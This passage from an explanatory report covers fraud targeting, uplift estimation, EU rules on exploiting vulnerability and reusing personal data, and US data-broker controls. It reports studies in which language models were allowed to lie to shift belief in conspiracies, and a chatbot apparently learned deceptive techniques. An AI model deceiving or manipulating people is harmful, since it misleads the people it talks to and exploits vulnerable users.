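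In the experiment by Matz and colleagues where people saw only one iPhone ad, extraverts were willing to pay more whichever version they saw. This doesn't establish that extraverts are easier to persuade in general, because the experiment didn't measure what they would have offered without an ad. They may already have liked iPhones more. A response model would rank them highly even if the ad had no effect on them.

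### Why one person's uplift is hard to estimate

An experiment with a control group measures average uplift well, but many different patterns of individual effects can produce the same average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of a control group supports a policy, compared with 40% of people who have talked to a chatbot. The chatbot may have persuaded 10% of people and left everyone else as they were. It could also have persuaded 40% and turned all of the other 30%, who would have supported the policy anyway, against it. Both stories give exactly the same totals. If p₀ is the level of support without the conversation and p₁ the level with it, the share of people persuaded can be anywhere between

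p₁ − p₀ and min(p₁, 1 − p₀),

or between 10% and 40% here (the lower limit is zero if support falls).

Asking people before and after the conversation helps, but answers also drift for other reasons. A man whose answer moves from 50 to 60 might have made the same change after a conversation about gardening instead. The control group shows how much answers drift on average, but not how much his would have drifted.

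Researchers can instead estimate the average effect for people who share a trait, but this needs far more participants. For example, a trial of 1,000 people might be just large enough to detect an average effect of 8 points. Testing whether lonely people, who make up half the sample, move 4 points further than the rest would take 16,000. Each group's estimate is about 1.4 times as uncertain as the overall average because it uses half the people, and subtracting one estimate from the other multiplies the uncertainty by 1.4 again, which doubles it. The difference is also half the size of the average effect, so it is four times as hard to distinguish from noise. Because precision grows with the square root of the sample size, the trial needs 16 times as many people.

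Fraudsters can identify susceptible people more easily than campaigns can identify persuadable voters. Hardly anyone pays a fraudster unprompted, so each payment is evidence that the fraudster's approach caused it, even without a control group. The difficulty of identifying persuadable voters therefore gives little protection to people already in a fraudster's payment records.

### Why fraud may be different

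Average effects matter in politics because elections depend on totals, but a fraud can make money from a handful of people even if everyone else ignores it. If tailoring moved one person in 500 by 50 points on a 100-point scale and had no effect on anyone else, the average would rise by only 0.1 points. Even with almost 77,000 participants, the 2025 estimate of the benefit of personalisation was uncertain by about 0.2 points either way, so an effect of this size would be too small to detect. Yet if those people paid a fraudster, there would be 2,000 victims in every million people contacted. Nobody has shown that such a group exists, but a small average gain does not rule it out.

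There is some evidence that deception is not especially good at producing extreme responses. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise or lower average belief, but large changes were more common when it argued against the theory. Participants risked no money by believing a conspiracy theory, so this may not carry over to people deciding whether to send money.

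Experiments that measure actions are closer to fraud than those that measure only attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work showing that AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to act. A message that changes someone's mind may therefore be poor at getting them to pay. In their own donation experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI model raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. The money was real but, unlike in fraud, it came from a tiny windfall and went to a genuine charity.

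The AI models' effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the same team contacted participants again, typically ten months later. This matters a great deal to a party campaigning long before an election, but less to a fraudster, who needs the effect to last only until the payment goes through.

Fraudsters also use personal data to make lies believable, which these experiments did not test. The political experiments used personal data mainly to choose or adjust arguments. A caller who claims to be from the bank can sound believable by mentioning the victim's last purchase or the name of their branch, without a personality profile or a theory about which arguments appeal to whom.

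The phishing trial by Heiding and colleagues used personal facts, but the ordinary spam in the comparison group differed in other ways too, so the trial can't show how much the personal facts contributed. A better test would send equally well-written emails with and without the personal facts to randomly chosen volunteers, and count how many entered a password on a harmless test page. It would also need enough volunteers to show whether the facts worked much better on a few kinds of people than on everyone else.

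## European Union limits on exploiting vulnerability and reusing personal data

Fraudsters can use personal data to make their lies believable, and a lender might use it to find customers with little resistance to a sales pitch. Another company has probably already collected the data they need. European Union law restricts both reusing such data and exploiting the people it describes. The main data law is the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). The AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, bans AI systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities.

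### One score and three uses

Suppose a bank scores each customer's risk of falling for a scam, using age, payment history and any scams the customer has reported. The fraud team phones high scorers before it releases a large transfer. The sales team then asks for the scores, reasoning that people who give in to a scammer may also give in to a salesman offering an expensive investment. Later, a high-interest lender offers to buy the scores.

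Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires an organisation to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use it later in a way that is incompatible with them. This is purpose limitation. It isn't a complete ban on new purposes, as Funta and Kohlenz (2026) point out. If the person has not consented to the new purpose and no law provides for it, Article 6(4) requires the organisation to weigh several factors, which Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 6* summarises. For the bank, they come out roughly like this:

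| Factor | Fraud team | Sales team | Outside lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the original purpose | Close, since both concern the customer's money | Weak | None |
| Context of collection | Customers expect a bank to look out for scams | Few customers would expect a sales pitch based on the score | Customers may never have heard of the lender |
| Consequences | A phone call or a short delay | Pressure to buy an unsuitable product | Debt at high interest |
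| Safeguards | Few staff see the score | Staff who see it earn money from sales | The bank loses control of it |

The nature of the data also counts. A score that may hint at a failing memory calls for caution whoever uses it.

The bank collected the payment records to make payments, so even the fraud team's use is a new purpose. That use would probably pass the test, but the other two would probably fail, the lender's most clearly. The test depends on what the data is used for, whichever department uses it. If the sales team received a list of high scorers only to exclude them from a campaign for risky investments, the purpose would still be protection.

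The GDPR also treats research and statistics as compatible purposes, provided the organisation takes suitable precautions. The bank could therefore study which kinds of customer fall for scams, but it could not use the statistics exemption to justify decisions about a named customer.

Passing the compatibility test may not be enough. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* explains that Article 6(4) is not itself a legal ground, so the bank needs one from elsewhere in the law, such as a contract with the customer or its own legitimate interests. The bank could also avoid the test by asking customers to consent to the sales use, but, as with compulsive gamblers, consent would protect the most susceptible customers least.

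Article 21 gives customers the right to object to direct marketing, including any related profiling. The bank cannot weigh this objection against its own interests, as it can with some other objections. It must stop using the customer's data for marketing but may still use the score to catch scams, so the right is well suited to dual-use data. However, customers have to know about the marketing and object to it, and someone who trusts the salesman has no reason to do so.

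### What the AI Act's ban requires

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act forbids companies to sell, deploy or use an AI system that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban covers only systems whose aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*.

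The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) discuss each of these conditions, all of which must hold at once. The guidelines recommend a narrow reading, partly because the fines are the highest in the Act, at up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the Act.

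Under the Act, an **AI system** infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions. A response model like Epsilon's would qualify, but a list of sweepstakes players or a rule written by a person, such as "phone everyone over 75", would not. The ban therefore doesn't cover fraudsters who work from a plain sucker list, though fraud is still a crime.

The vulnerability must result from belonging to one of the listed groups. The guidelines' examples include a system that targets older people with scams by exploiting their reduced cognitive capacity, and an algorithm that advertises predatory financial products to people in low-income postcodes who are in a dire financial situation. In the second example, postcode is a proxy for poverty, so a company can't escape the ban just by leaving income out of its model. Looser proxies, such as phone brand, don't count, even if they partly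 reflect income.

A model may also learn to target poor people even if nobody designed it to. Under the guidelines, accidental bias does not automatically count as exploitation, but it does if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against people, knows that serious harm is likely and fails to correct the bias. This could matter for ad systems that learn from clicks, such as Meta's. It also gives companies a reason not to check their systems for such bias, and Sky Betting and Gaming's harm model had a similar problem.

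**Material distortion** means leading people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. This is close to uplift, but the effect must also be substantial. An offer to a gambler who would have bet the same amount anyway would not qualify, even if it looks exploitative. Regulators don't have to measure the effect on each person, which would be nearly impossible. A plausible causal link is enough, and nobody has to prove intent.

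**Significant harm** can be financial. Under the guidelines, its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and how separate losses add up. One $20 cheque to one of Epsilon's clients would hardly be significant for most people, but more than 20 such cheques would total over $400, which could be serious for someone on a small pension.

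### Loneliness, bereavement, addiction and earlier fraud

The Act's list leaves out much of what fraudsters look for:

| Vulnerability | Taken alone | What could bring the case inside Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Outside | The system also exploits old age, disability or poverty |
| Bereavement | Probably outside | A partner's death has left the person poor or in debt |
| Addiction | In doubt | The addiction counts as a disability, or has led to heavy debt |
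| Having paid a fraudster | Outside | The record stands in for old age, or the fraud has led to heavy debt |

The guidelines exclude "grievances or loneliness" because anyone may experience them. "Grievances" normally means complaints, but here it may be a mistake for "grief", since it appears beside "loneliness". Even if it isn't, the same reasoning would exclude bereavement.

It is less clear whether the Act covers people with an addiction. Its definition of disability includes long-term mental impairments that, together with other barriers, keep a person from taking a full part in society. A severe gambling addiction might meet that definition, but many milder ones would not. Heavy debt is more likely to be covered, because the guidelines accept that temporary economic troubles, including over-indebtedness and unemployment, may count. A man in RTM's position might therefore be covered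 if he had debts.

Past victims are less protected because having paid a fraudster is not an age, a disability or an economic situation, even though it predicts another payment better than most traits do. Victims' records could be a proxy for old age only if the two were closely linked, and the mail-fraud databases included victims from their 20s to their 80s.

The neighbouring ban in Article 5(1)(a) fills part of this gap by protecting everyone, but only against subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. It would cover a chatbot that pretends to love a lonely man and then takes his savings. It might also cover a chatbot like the one in the therapy experiment, since the European Commission accepts that a system can learn deceptive techniques without anyone intending it.

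A loan offered to people when they are lonely is a harder case if it is described accurately. Under the guidelines, a company manipulates consumers if it secretly reads their emotions to offer higher prices when they are most likely to buy. A secret loneliness score might be similar. Disclosing the score would not make the customer any less lonely, but it would make either ban harder to apply.

### Building a score and using it

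The bank does not breach the exploitation ban by building its scam-risk model. The ban applies to systems that exploit people, and under the guidelines it does not cover lawful banking systems that use age or economic situation to protect vulnerable customers. The Act also exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

The EU ban on AI systems that exploit vulnerability covers sales as well as use, so it can apply before anybody loses money. A company that sold software for finding confused pensioners to defraud could break the law with its first sale.

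Whether the prohibition applies is less clear if the bank keeps its model and sells only the scores. The lender has a list of names and numbers, which is not an AI system. But the bank used an AI system to make the list, and if it knew what the lender planned, that use was arguably part of the exploitation. The guidelines do not discuss this case under Article 5(1)(b). The same question would arise if a European company did what Epsilon did.

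Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, the ban on social scoring, prohibits some uses of AI to score people over time on their behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies only if the score leads to worse treatment that is disproportionate or unjustified, or that takes place in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. Under the guidelines, it can apply even when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it. In their example, an insurer obtains a customer's spending records from a bank and uses them to refuse life insurance or raise the premium, although the records have no bearing on eligibility.

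If the lender charged high scorers more interest because they rarely question a price, the case would be much the same. A regulator would not have to show that the customers were old, disabled or poor, or that they suffered significant harm. This ban would be harder to apply to a loan offer at the ordinary rate, since such an offer is not obviously worse treatment.

The GDPR applies earlier than any of these bans, because calculating the score already uses personal data. A regulator could act before the lender uses the scores, by stopping the bank from sharing them.

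### Profiling for ads

The Digital Services Act adds limits for online platforms such as social networks. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes two of them. Platforms may not show ads based on profiling that uses the GDPR's special categories of data, which include health, religion and sexual orientation. They also may not show a user ads based on profiling if they know with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor. Both rules apply even if the user consents.

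These rules would prevent a platform that knew a girl was 13 from choosing a beauty ad for her because she had deleted a selfie. For an adult, it would depend on whether the data revealed something about health, such as depression. The Court of Justice has held that data can belong to a special category even if it reveals the sensitive fact only indirectly. Debt, loneliness and past payments to fraudsters are not special categories, so a platform could use them to pick an audience for loan ads unless another law prevented it.

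The limits also do not apply outside the platform. If the bank's sales team used the scores to send letters or choose offers for the bank's own website, only the other laws would apply. The largest platforms have a broader duty to assess and reduce systemic risks from their advertising and recommendation systems. Those risks could include the tendency to show more scam ads to people who have clicked on one.

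### Enforcement so far

In October 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined LinkedIn €310 million under the GDPR for analysing its members' behaviour to target ads without a valid legal basis. In 2026 a Microsoft subsidiary received a record fine over sensitive data from Grindr, a gay dating app, according to a headline in *Digitaler Omnibus* from the German news site netzpolitik.org. In June 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target European users by their LinkedIn group membership, after the European Commission had asked under the Digital Services Act whether this could reveal sensitive data.

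These cases concerned how companies obtained and used data. None of them tested the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed loosening some of these rules. Its package would amend the GDPR, the cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act to reduce companies' costs (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

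The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal for a company that could not identify the people in it. A lender that bought scores listed by customer number might then have claimed that the GDPR did not apply. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states would keep the present definition. They would still make many uses of data easier, including training AI on personal data. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, criticises them for often doing so at the expense of privacy.

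Another concern is whether people will be able to discover misuse of their data. A European Trade Union Institute study mentioned in *Digitaler Omnibus* concludes that the Commission's proposal weakens workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers have requested their data to defend themselves against the company. The right of access matters to customers too. By requesting his records, RTM learned how Sky Betting and Gaming had profiled him.

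### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission published another proposal, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the main EU directive on unfair commercial practices. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on it.

Consumer law already protects some people whom the AI Act leaves out. When a trader's practice affects a group that is especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or "credulity", a court can judge the practice by its effect on that group instead of on the average consumer. A record of having paid several fraudsters is good evidence of credulity. Consumer law also doesn't require proof of significant harm. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposal would keep credulity and add any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment. Bereavement would often meet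 that standard, but loneliness might do so only in severe cases.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that online vulnerability depends on the situation, and that tiredness, money worries or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. If so, a test of gravity misses many of the moments that a response model can detect, such as when someone with otherwise good judgment takes out a loan late at night while tired.

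The proposal would extend the Digital Services Act's two limits on profiling for ads to other traders, including the bank and the lender. It would also ban harmful personalised prices if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is vulnerable. Companies could face fines of up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

The proposal does not contain a general ban on ads that exploit vulnerability. In its 2025 consultation, the Commission had named ads that take advantage of personal problems, financial difficulties or negative mental states, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025). The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban, which the consumer organisation BEUC had also requested. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives "eating disorder" and "fragile senior" as examples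 of labels in the profiles that companies trade. The first concerns health, so the proposal would stop traders from using it to target ads. The second might not be covered if it reflected only age and spending habits.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question whether it is coherent and can protect people effectively. They have good reason to question it on exploitative ads, which it does not ban.

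### Fraudsters ignore the rules

Purpose limits constrain companies that try to obey the law, but fraudsters will not carry out a compatibility test before using a sucker list. The limits also do nothing about the payment records that fraudsters keep themselves.

But fraudsters rely on lawful companies for much of their other data. For example, Epsilon's models could not have used charity donors' data if the charities had been unable to pass it on for other organisations' marketing. Purpose limits also cover companies that commit no fraud but sell legal products to people who cannot resist them.

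Purpose limits mean a thief could steal the bank's scores from fewer places, but the fraud team's copy still needs good security.

### Protection also needs data

The same rules could make it harder to protect people. If the bank wanted to warn another bank that scammers were targeting a customer, it would need to justify sharing the customer's data. This is manageable when the aim is to stop fraud, because that purpose is close to the one the data was collected for and customers would expect the sharing.

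Britain has made such sharing easier. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* explains that British law now presumes that safeguarding vulnerable people is a compatible purpose. The EU could copy this, but it would need to define safeguarding narrowly. Otherwise the bank's sales team could describe a call to sell an expensive "protected" account as safeguarding.

If the bank's score revealed signs of dementia, the obstacle would be bigger, because the GDPR's stricter rules for health data would apply. Explicit consent is the usual way to satisfy those rules, but the customer might be unable to give it. A national law could allow the bank to use the score to protect the customer without consent, while limiting who sees the result.

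The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) argues that special rules for vulnerable consumers are redundant and bad for privacy, since companies might have to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. The proposed Digital Fairness Act addresses the privacy objection by stating that traders need not process extra data to comply with its rules on ads and prices. This protects privacy but lets a company avoid the rules by not finding out which consumers are vulnerable. The lender who had bought the scam-risk scores could not avoid them this way, since a company that uses a score to find vulnerable people can hardly claim not to know who they are.

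### The company judges itself first

The bank's own staff decide whether the sales team's plan is compatible, and the bank profits if they say yes. Conaty notes in *Subjects' data and GDPR* that little guidance on the question has appeared since the GDPR took effect, though older guidance and cases may still apply.

The bank's decision about reusing customers' data has to reflect what they could reasonably expect when the bank collected it, according to Thomas Helbing's *Principles Relating to Processing*. The GDPR also requires the bank to be able to show that it complied, so a regulator can ask for the bank's reasoning and overrule its decision.

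That only works if a regulator finds out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sales team's use of the scores would earn the bank €2 million, and that regulators discover one such case in 20. A bank that cared only about money would then be deterred only by a fine of more than €40 million. The GDPR's maximum for this breach is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a bank with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined at most €40 million, which is not quite enough. If regulators discovered one case in five, a fine of just over €10 million would be enough. Regulators could discover more cases by requiring the bank to log every use of the score and checking the logs for sales staff.

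## United States controls on who can buy consumer data

The GDPR's limits on personal data still apply when the data is put to a new use. The United States has no general federal law of this kind, so a company can usually sell personal data unless a specific rule forbids it. Those rules mostly control access, either by restricting who can buy certain data or by letting people delete their records before anyone buys them.

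### What a buyer can get

In 2013 the majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee questioned nine large data brokers for *A Review of the Data Broker Industry*. The staff found that brokers sorted households into marketing groups with names such as "Rural and Barely Making It", "Retiring on Empty: Singles" and "Credit Crunched: City Families". Three brokers, including Epsilon, refused to identify their customers. Epsilon employees were selling lists to mail fraudsters at the time.

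Labels like these are rough proxies for susceptibility. People in debt have more reason to hope that an offer of easy money is real, and a new widow may be managing the family's savings for the first time. Brokers hold data on bereavement too. In January 2014 the retailer OfficeMax mailed an Illinois man a discount offer with "Daughter Killed in Car Crash" on the address label. The company blamed an error in a mailing list it had rented.

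Recent evidence on prices comes from a case against Datamasters, a Texas company that resells other brokers' data. California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, fined it for failing to register as a data broker. CalPrivacy's *Order of Decision* (2025) reproduces parts of the company's sales material:

| What Datamasters offered | Quantity | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Postal addresses listed under "Alzheimer's" | 435,245 | Not shown |
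| Postal addresses listed under "Addiction" | 133,142 | Not shown |
| Names from a national consumer database | Orders of 5,000 | From 4 cents a name |
| A whole consumer database, for unlimited use | 219 million records | About $9,500 |

The company also advertised lists of older people and of homeowners with high-interest mortgages, as well as 3,370 "Consumer Predictor Models", which are ready-made response models covering subjects such as investments and health purchases.

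Such prices would hardly deter a fraudster. In the invented example where letters cost $1 each, the fraudster earned $150,000 from the model's 50,000 names. Buying that many names at 4 cents each would cost $2,000. Anyone who bought the whole database would get about 23,000 records per dollar, each with up to 350 pieces of information. Even if a ban on selling sensitive labels removed every field for illness or debt, a fraudster with a list of past victims could use the remaining data to train a response model.

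Researchers at Duke University tested how carefully data brokers check their buyers. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data*, Kim (2023) contacted 37 brokers and found 11 willing to sell mental-health data. The most responsive brokers asked what the data was for, but Kim saw no sign that they checked the answer. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023) bought records on named members of the armed forces for as little as 12 cents each. One broker told them they could skip its identity check if they paid by wire transfer.

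### Purpose and identity checks for credit data

The strictest American control on who can buy consumer data is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers companies that collect information about people and supply it for decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. These companies may sell a report on someone only to a buyer with a permitted purpose, such as deciding on that person's loan application. The buyer must identify itself and certify its purpose, and the seller must make a reasonable effort to verify both. Marketing is not a permitted purpose, except for firm offers of credit or insurance to people on a preselected list.

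Whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies depends largely on how the seller expects buyers to use the information. It covers a report on someone's debts that a lender buys to decide whether to approve a loan. It usually doesn't cover a broker's list of people who seem to be in debt if the broker sells it only for marketing, so a swindler can face fewer legal restrictions when buying the list than a lender does when buying the report.

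Checks under the Act can also fail. In 2006 the broker ChoicePoint agreed to pay $15 million after selling the records of more than 163,000 people to identity thieves who posed as businesses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of missing obvious warning signs, such as applicants who gave a rented mailbox as their business address. In 2012 the FTC said Equifax, one of the three big credit bureaus, had sold more than 17,000 lists of people behind on their mortgages to companies that should not have received them. One buyer resold lists to firms that pitched debt relief to people in financial trouble. Equifax did not deal directly with those firms, so checking its own customers' identities would not have been enough to keep the lists from them.

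LeapLab, another broker, sold data to a fraudster without being tricked, according to a complaint the FTC filed in December 2014. It bought payday loan applications containing people's Social Security and bank account numbers. It sold about 5% of them to lenders for $10 to $150 each, and the rest to non-lenders for about 50 cents each. One of these non-lenders, Ideal Financial Solutions, used the account numbers to take millions of dollars from people who had never agreed to pay it, so it did not need to find people who were gullible.

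At those prices, 1,000 applications would bring in between $500 and $7,500 from lenders and $475 from everyone else. The applications that lenders didn't want could have provided from 6% to almost half of LeapLab's revenue. Since LeapLab had already paid for them, it had a reason to sell them to anyone who would buy them.

Under a 2016 settlement, LeapLab and its owner had to destroy their consumer data and stop selling sensitive personal information. The settlement included a $5.7 million judgment, which the FTC suspended because the defendants could not pay. The FTC had relied on its general power to stop unfair business practices, so it acted only after people had lost money. A rule requiring sellers to verify every buyer's business before a sale could have stopped Ideal Financial from getting the account numbers.

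### The withdrawn rule on data brokers

In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed applying the Fair Credit Reporting Act to many more data brokers. The Act would cover any company that sold data on someone's credit history, credit score, debt payments or income, whatever the buyer's purpose. It would also cover credit header data, which is the names, addresses and Social Security numbers that credit bureaus take from their files and sell separately. According to Orrick's *CFPB withdraws its proposed rule on data brokers* (2025), the aim was to limit sales for purposes outside the Act, such as marketing.

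The Bureau argued that scammers used brokers' data both to choose targets and to make their approaches convincing. A list of people in debt helps scammers choose targets, and an address or Social Security number helps a caller pass as someone's bank. The proposal would have made both kinds of data harder to buy legally. Fraudsters could have switched to lists based on illness, bereavement or sweepstakes entries, which the proposal would have restricted less because those facts were not among its four kinds of financial data.

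The Bureau withdrew the proposal on 15 May 2025, after the change of administration. The Hill's *CFPB withdraws proposed rule cracking down on data brokers* reports that the acting director, Russell Vought, called the proposal "not necessary or appropriate at this time". According to American Banker's *CFPB kills proposal to rein in data brokers*, the Bureau also said in its withdrawal notice that the proposal did not match its current interpretation of the Act, which it was revising. The Consumer Data Industry Association welcomed the withdrawal, saying that the proposal went beyond both the plain text of the Act and the Bureau's authority (CDIA, 2025).

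Congress could settle the question of the Bureau's authority by extending the Act itself. It is harder to judge whether the rule would have reduced fraud, because it never took effect and fraudsters can also get data from breaches and from one another.

### Buyers in foreign-adversary countries

A federal law, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024, forbids data brokers to supply sensitive data on Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 adds Cuba and Venezuela. California doesn't ban such sales but makes brokers disclose them each year when they register with the state.

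| Rule | Countries | Minimum number of people | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Act | Four | None | Bans brokers' sales of sensitive data |
| Justice Department rule | Six | More than 10,000 for health or financial data | Bans bulk sales |
| California registration | Four | None | Requires disclosure |

The thresholds make sense for national security, where one concern is that a foreign government could collect data on the whole population, but they are too high to stop fraud. Datamasters offered names in batches of 5,000, so a single batch of Alzheimer's records would fall below the Justice Department's threshold, though the 2024 Act could still apply.

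Thirty-three brokers reported in March 2026 that they had sold data to, or shared it with, "foreign actors" in the four countries during 2025. Bloomberg Government's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026) counts more than 500 brokers on the register, so about one in 16 gave this answer. The privacy group EPIC published their names, including Epsilon's, in *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026). Five of the 33 also said they collected people's precise locations.

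These answers don't establish that any broker broke the law. A "foreign actor" can be an ordinary company based in China as well as the Chinese government, and the register doesn't show which data went to whom or how much. Within two days of the list's publication, seven of the brokers told EPIC that they had filled in the form wrongly and had made no such sales. EPIC points out that other brokers may have made the opposite mistake and failed to report actual sales.

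CalPrivacy has started to penalise wrong answers, and in June 2026 it fined one of the 33 brokers $10,800 for an incorrect answer about foreign actors (CalPrivacy, *D/R Decision Resources, LLC*, 2026). The fine covers 54 days at the standard rate of $200 a day. CalPrivacy's September advisory, *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), warns that even honest mistakes break the law. It lists foreign actors, governments, police and AI developers among the recipients that brokers must disclose. A broker that sold lists to a fraudulent sweepstakes company in Florida would not have to disclose the sale under any of these categories.

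The foreign-recipient rules were not meant to prevent fraud and do little to stop it. The scam compounds where Gressel and colleagues' interviewees had worked are in Southeast Asia, and none of the six listed countries is there. The Justice Department rule requires American sellers to make buyers in other foreign countries promise not to pass the data on to the six, but a scam company in Cambodia could keep that promise and use the data itself.

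### California's single deletion request

California's Delete Act of 2023 also lets residents remove themselves from brokers' lists with a single request that goes to every registered broker through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). The platform opened in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August.

A California resident enters details such as a name, email address and phone number on the state's deletion platform, DROP, which turns them into scrambled codes. Brokers scramble their own records in the same way and look for matches, so they don't learn the details of people they have no record of. They must collect new requests at least every 45 days. When a broker finds a match, it must delete everything linked to that person, including inferred data, unless an exemption applies (JD Supra's *California Finalizes Delete Act Regulations Enabling One-click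 Data Deletion*). A susceptibility score would count as inferred data. Brokers must also keep a suppression list so that they don't add deleted people back when they buy more data (JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*).

White reports in *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike* that about 450,000 people had signed up for DROP by 7 August, when only 30% of registered brokers had begun processing requests. By early October, more than 550,000 people had signed up. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), 99% of those people had some data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100 brokers. More than 650 brokers were registered by then, but many would have had no data on a given person, so these figures don't show how often brokers deleted the data they had.

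Sign-ups amount to about 1.4% of California's population. The system can protect someone who uses it, but few names will be missing from a list of Californians that a fraudster buys. People with dementia are probably among the least likely to sign up on their own, although the law lets an authorised agent help.

The exemptions let brokers keep selling plenty of data. Brokers may keep information that people gave them directly, as well as public records, which can include bankruptcy filings and court papers that show who has inherited money. The Delete Act applies only to data brokers, so it doesn't cover a shop or betting company that collects data about its own customers for its own use. A deletion request would not have removed RTM's betting history from Sky Betting and Gaming's models, or a victim's name from a fraudster's payment records.

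Requests also reach only brokers that register. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* found signs that many don't. Datamasters first told CalPrivacy that it did no business in California, although a spreadsheet on its website described more than 200,000 records of California students. CalPrivacy fined it $45,000 ($200 a day for 225 days), less than the price of five copies of its consumer database. The order made Datamasters stop selling Californians' data, but it could still sell the same lists for the other 49 states and didn't have to check its buyers.

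The penalties for ignoring deletion requests are much higher. The Delete Act sets a fine of $200 per request per day, so a registered broker that failed to delete 10,000 people's data would face fines of $2 million a day. That should make brokers take the requests seriously, if CalPrivacy can tell when data remains. CalPrivacy's board has advanced proposed rules for the audits that the Act requires from 2028.

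### Senator Hassan's inquiry

Outside California, people generally have to contact each broker separately, if they can find out how. In August 2025 the magazine WIRED reported that dozens of brokers had used code to keep their opt-out pages out of search results. Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, questioned five of the companies as part of a wider inquiry into scams. The committee's minority staff published the answers in *Opt-Out Obstacles* in February 2026.

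6sense and IQVIA said they had added the code on purpose, partly to reduce spam. Comscore traced its code to a page from 2003, and Telesign blamed a default setting in its software. Telesign maintained that its opt-out had always been easy to find, but the committee's staff found some of the links on privacy pages of more than 9,000 words. Four companies made their opt-outs easier to find. The fifth, Findem, did not reply at first but improved its opt-out after the report appeared, according to a May supplement from the Joint Economic Committee Minority. In 2024, Findem had left 80% of privacy requests unprocessed, citing "insufficient data".

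Even people who find the form may get no reply. In a study described by UC Irvine (2025), nearly half of the brokers researchers contacted did not respond to legitimate requests. Hassan's staff did not accuse any of the five companies of selling data to scammers and did not measure how many scams started with brokers' data.

The staff estimated that identity theft after four large breaches, including those at Equifax in 2017 and National Public Data in 2023, had cost Americans $20.9 billion. The breaches exposed about 651 million records, nearly twice the US population, so the estimate counts many people more than once. The staff assumed that just over 30% of the people in a 2017 breach became victims of identity theft, and reduced this share by a tenth for each year after 2017. They then multiplied the number of victims by the share who lose money (58% to 69%) and by a median loss of $200.

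The 30% comes from a survey in which 31.7% of people notified of a breach had experienced fraud in the same year. Some of them would have been defrauded anyway, so the survey doesn't measure how much fraud the breaches caused. If 20% (an invented figure) would have been defrauded without a breach, the estimate would fall to less than $8 billion. The $200 may be too low, because it is a median and doesn't reflect how much the worst-hit victims lost. The total is therefore a rough guess.

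Requiring buyers to have a permitted purpose and pass an identity check does not stop a thief who breaks into a broker's database. Of these controls, only deletion still helps, because a thief cannot steal a record that the broker no longer has.

An October 2026 report by Hassan's staff looked at federal agencies. Hassan told Marketplace (*Sen. Maggie Hassan on financial scams*, 2026) that Americans had lost $260 billion to scammers in a year, and that the eight or more agencies responsible for dealing with scams don't coordinate well. She and the Republican senator Rick Scott have proposed a central system for reporting scams. It could help authorities notice when many victims come from the same broker's list, if investigators ask where the scammer got the victims' names.

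### Orders to delete models
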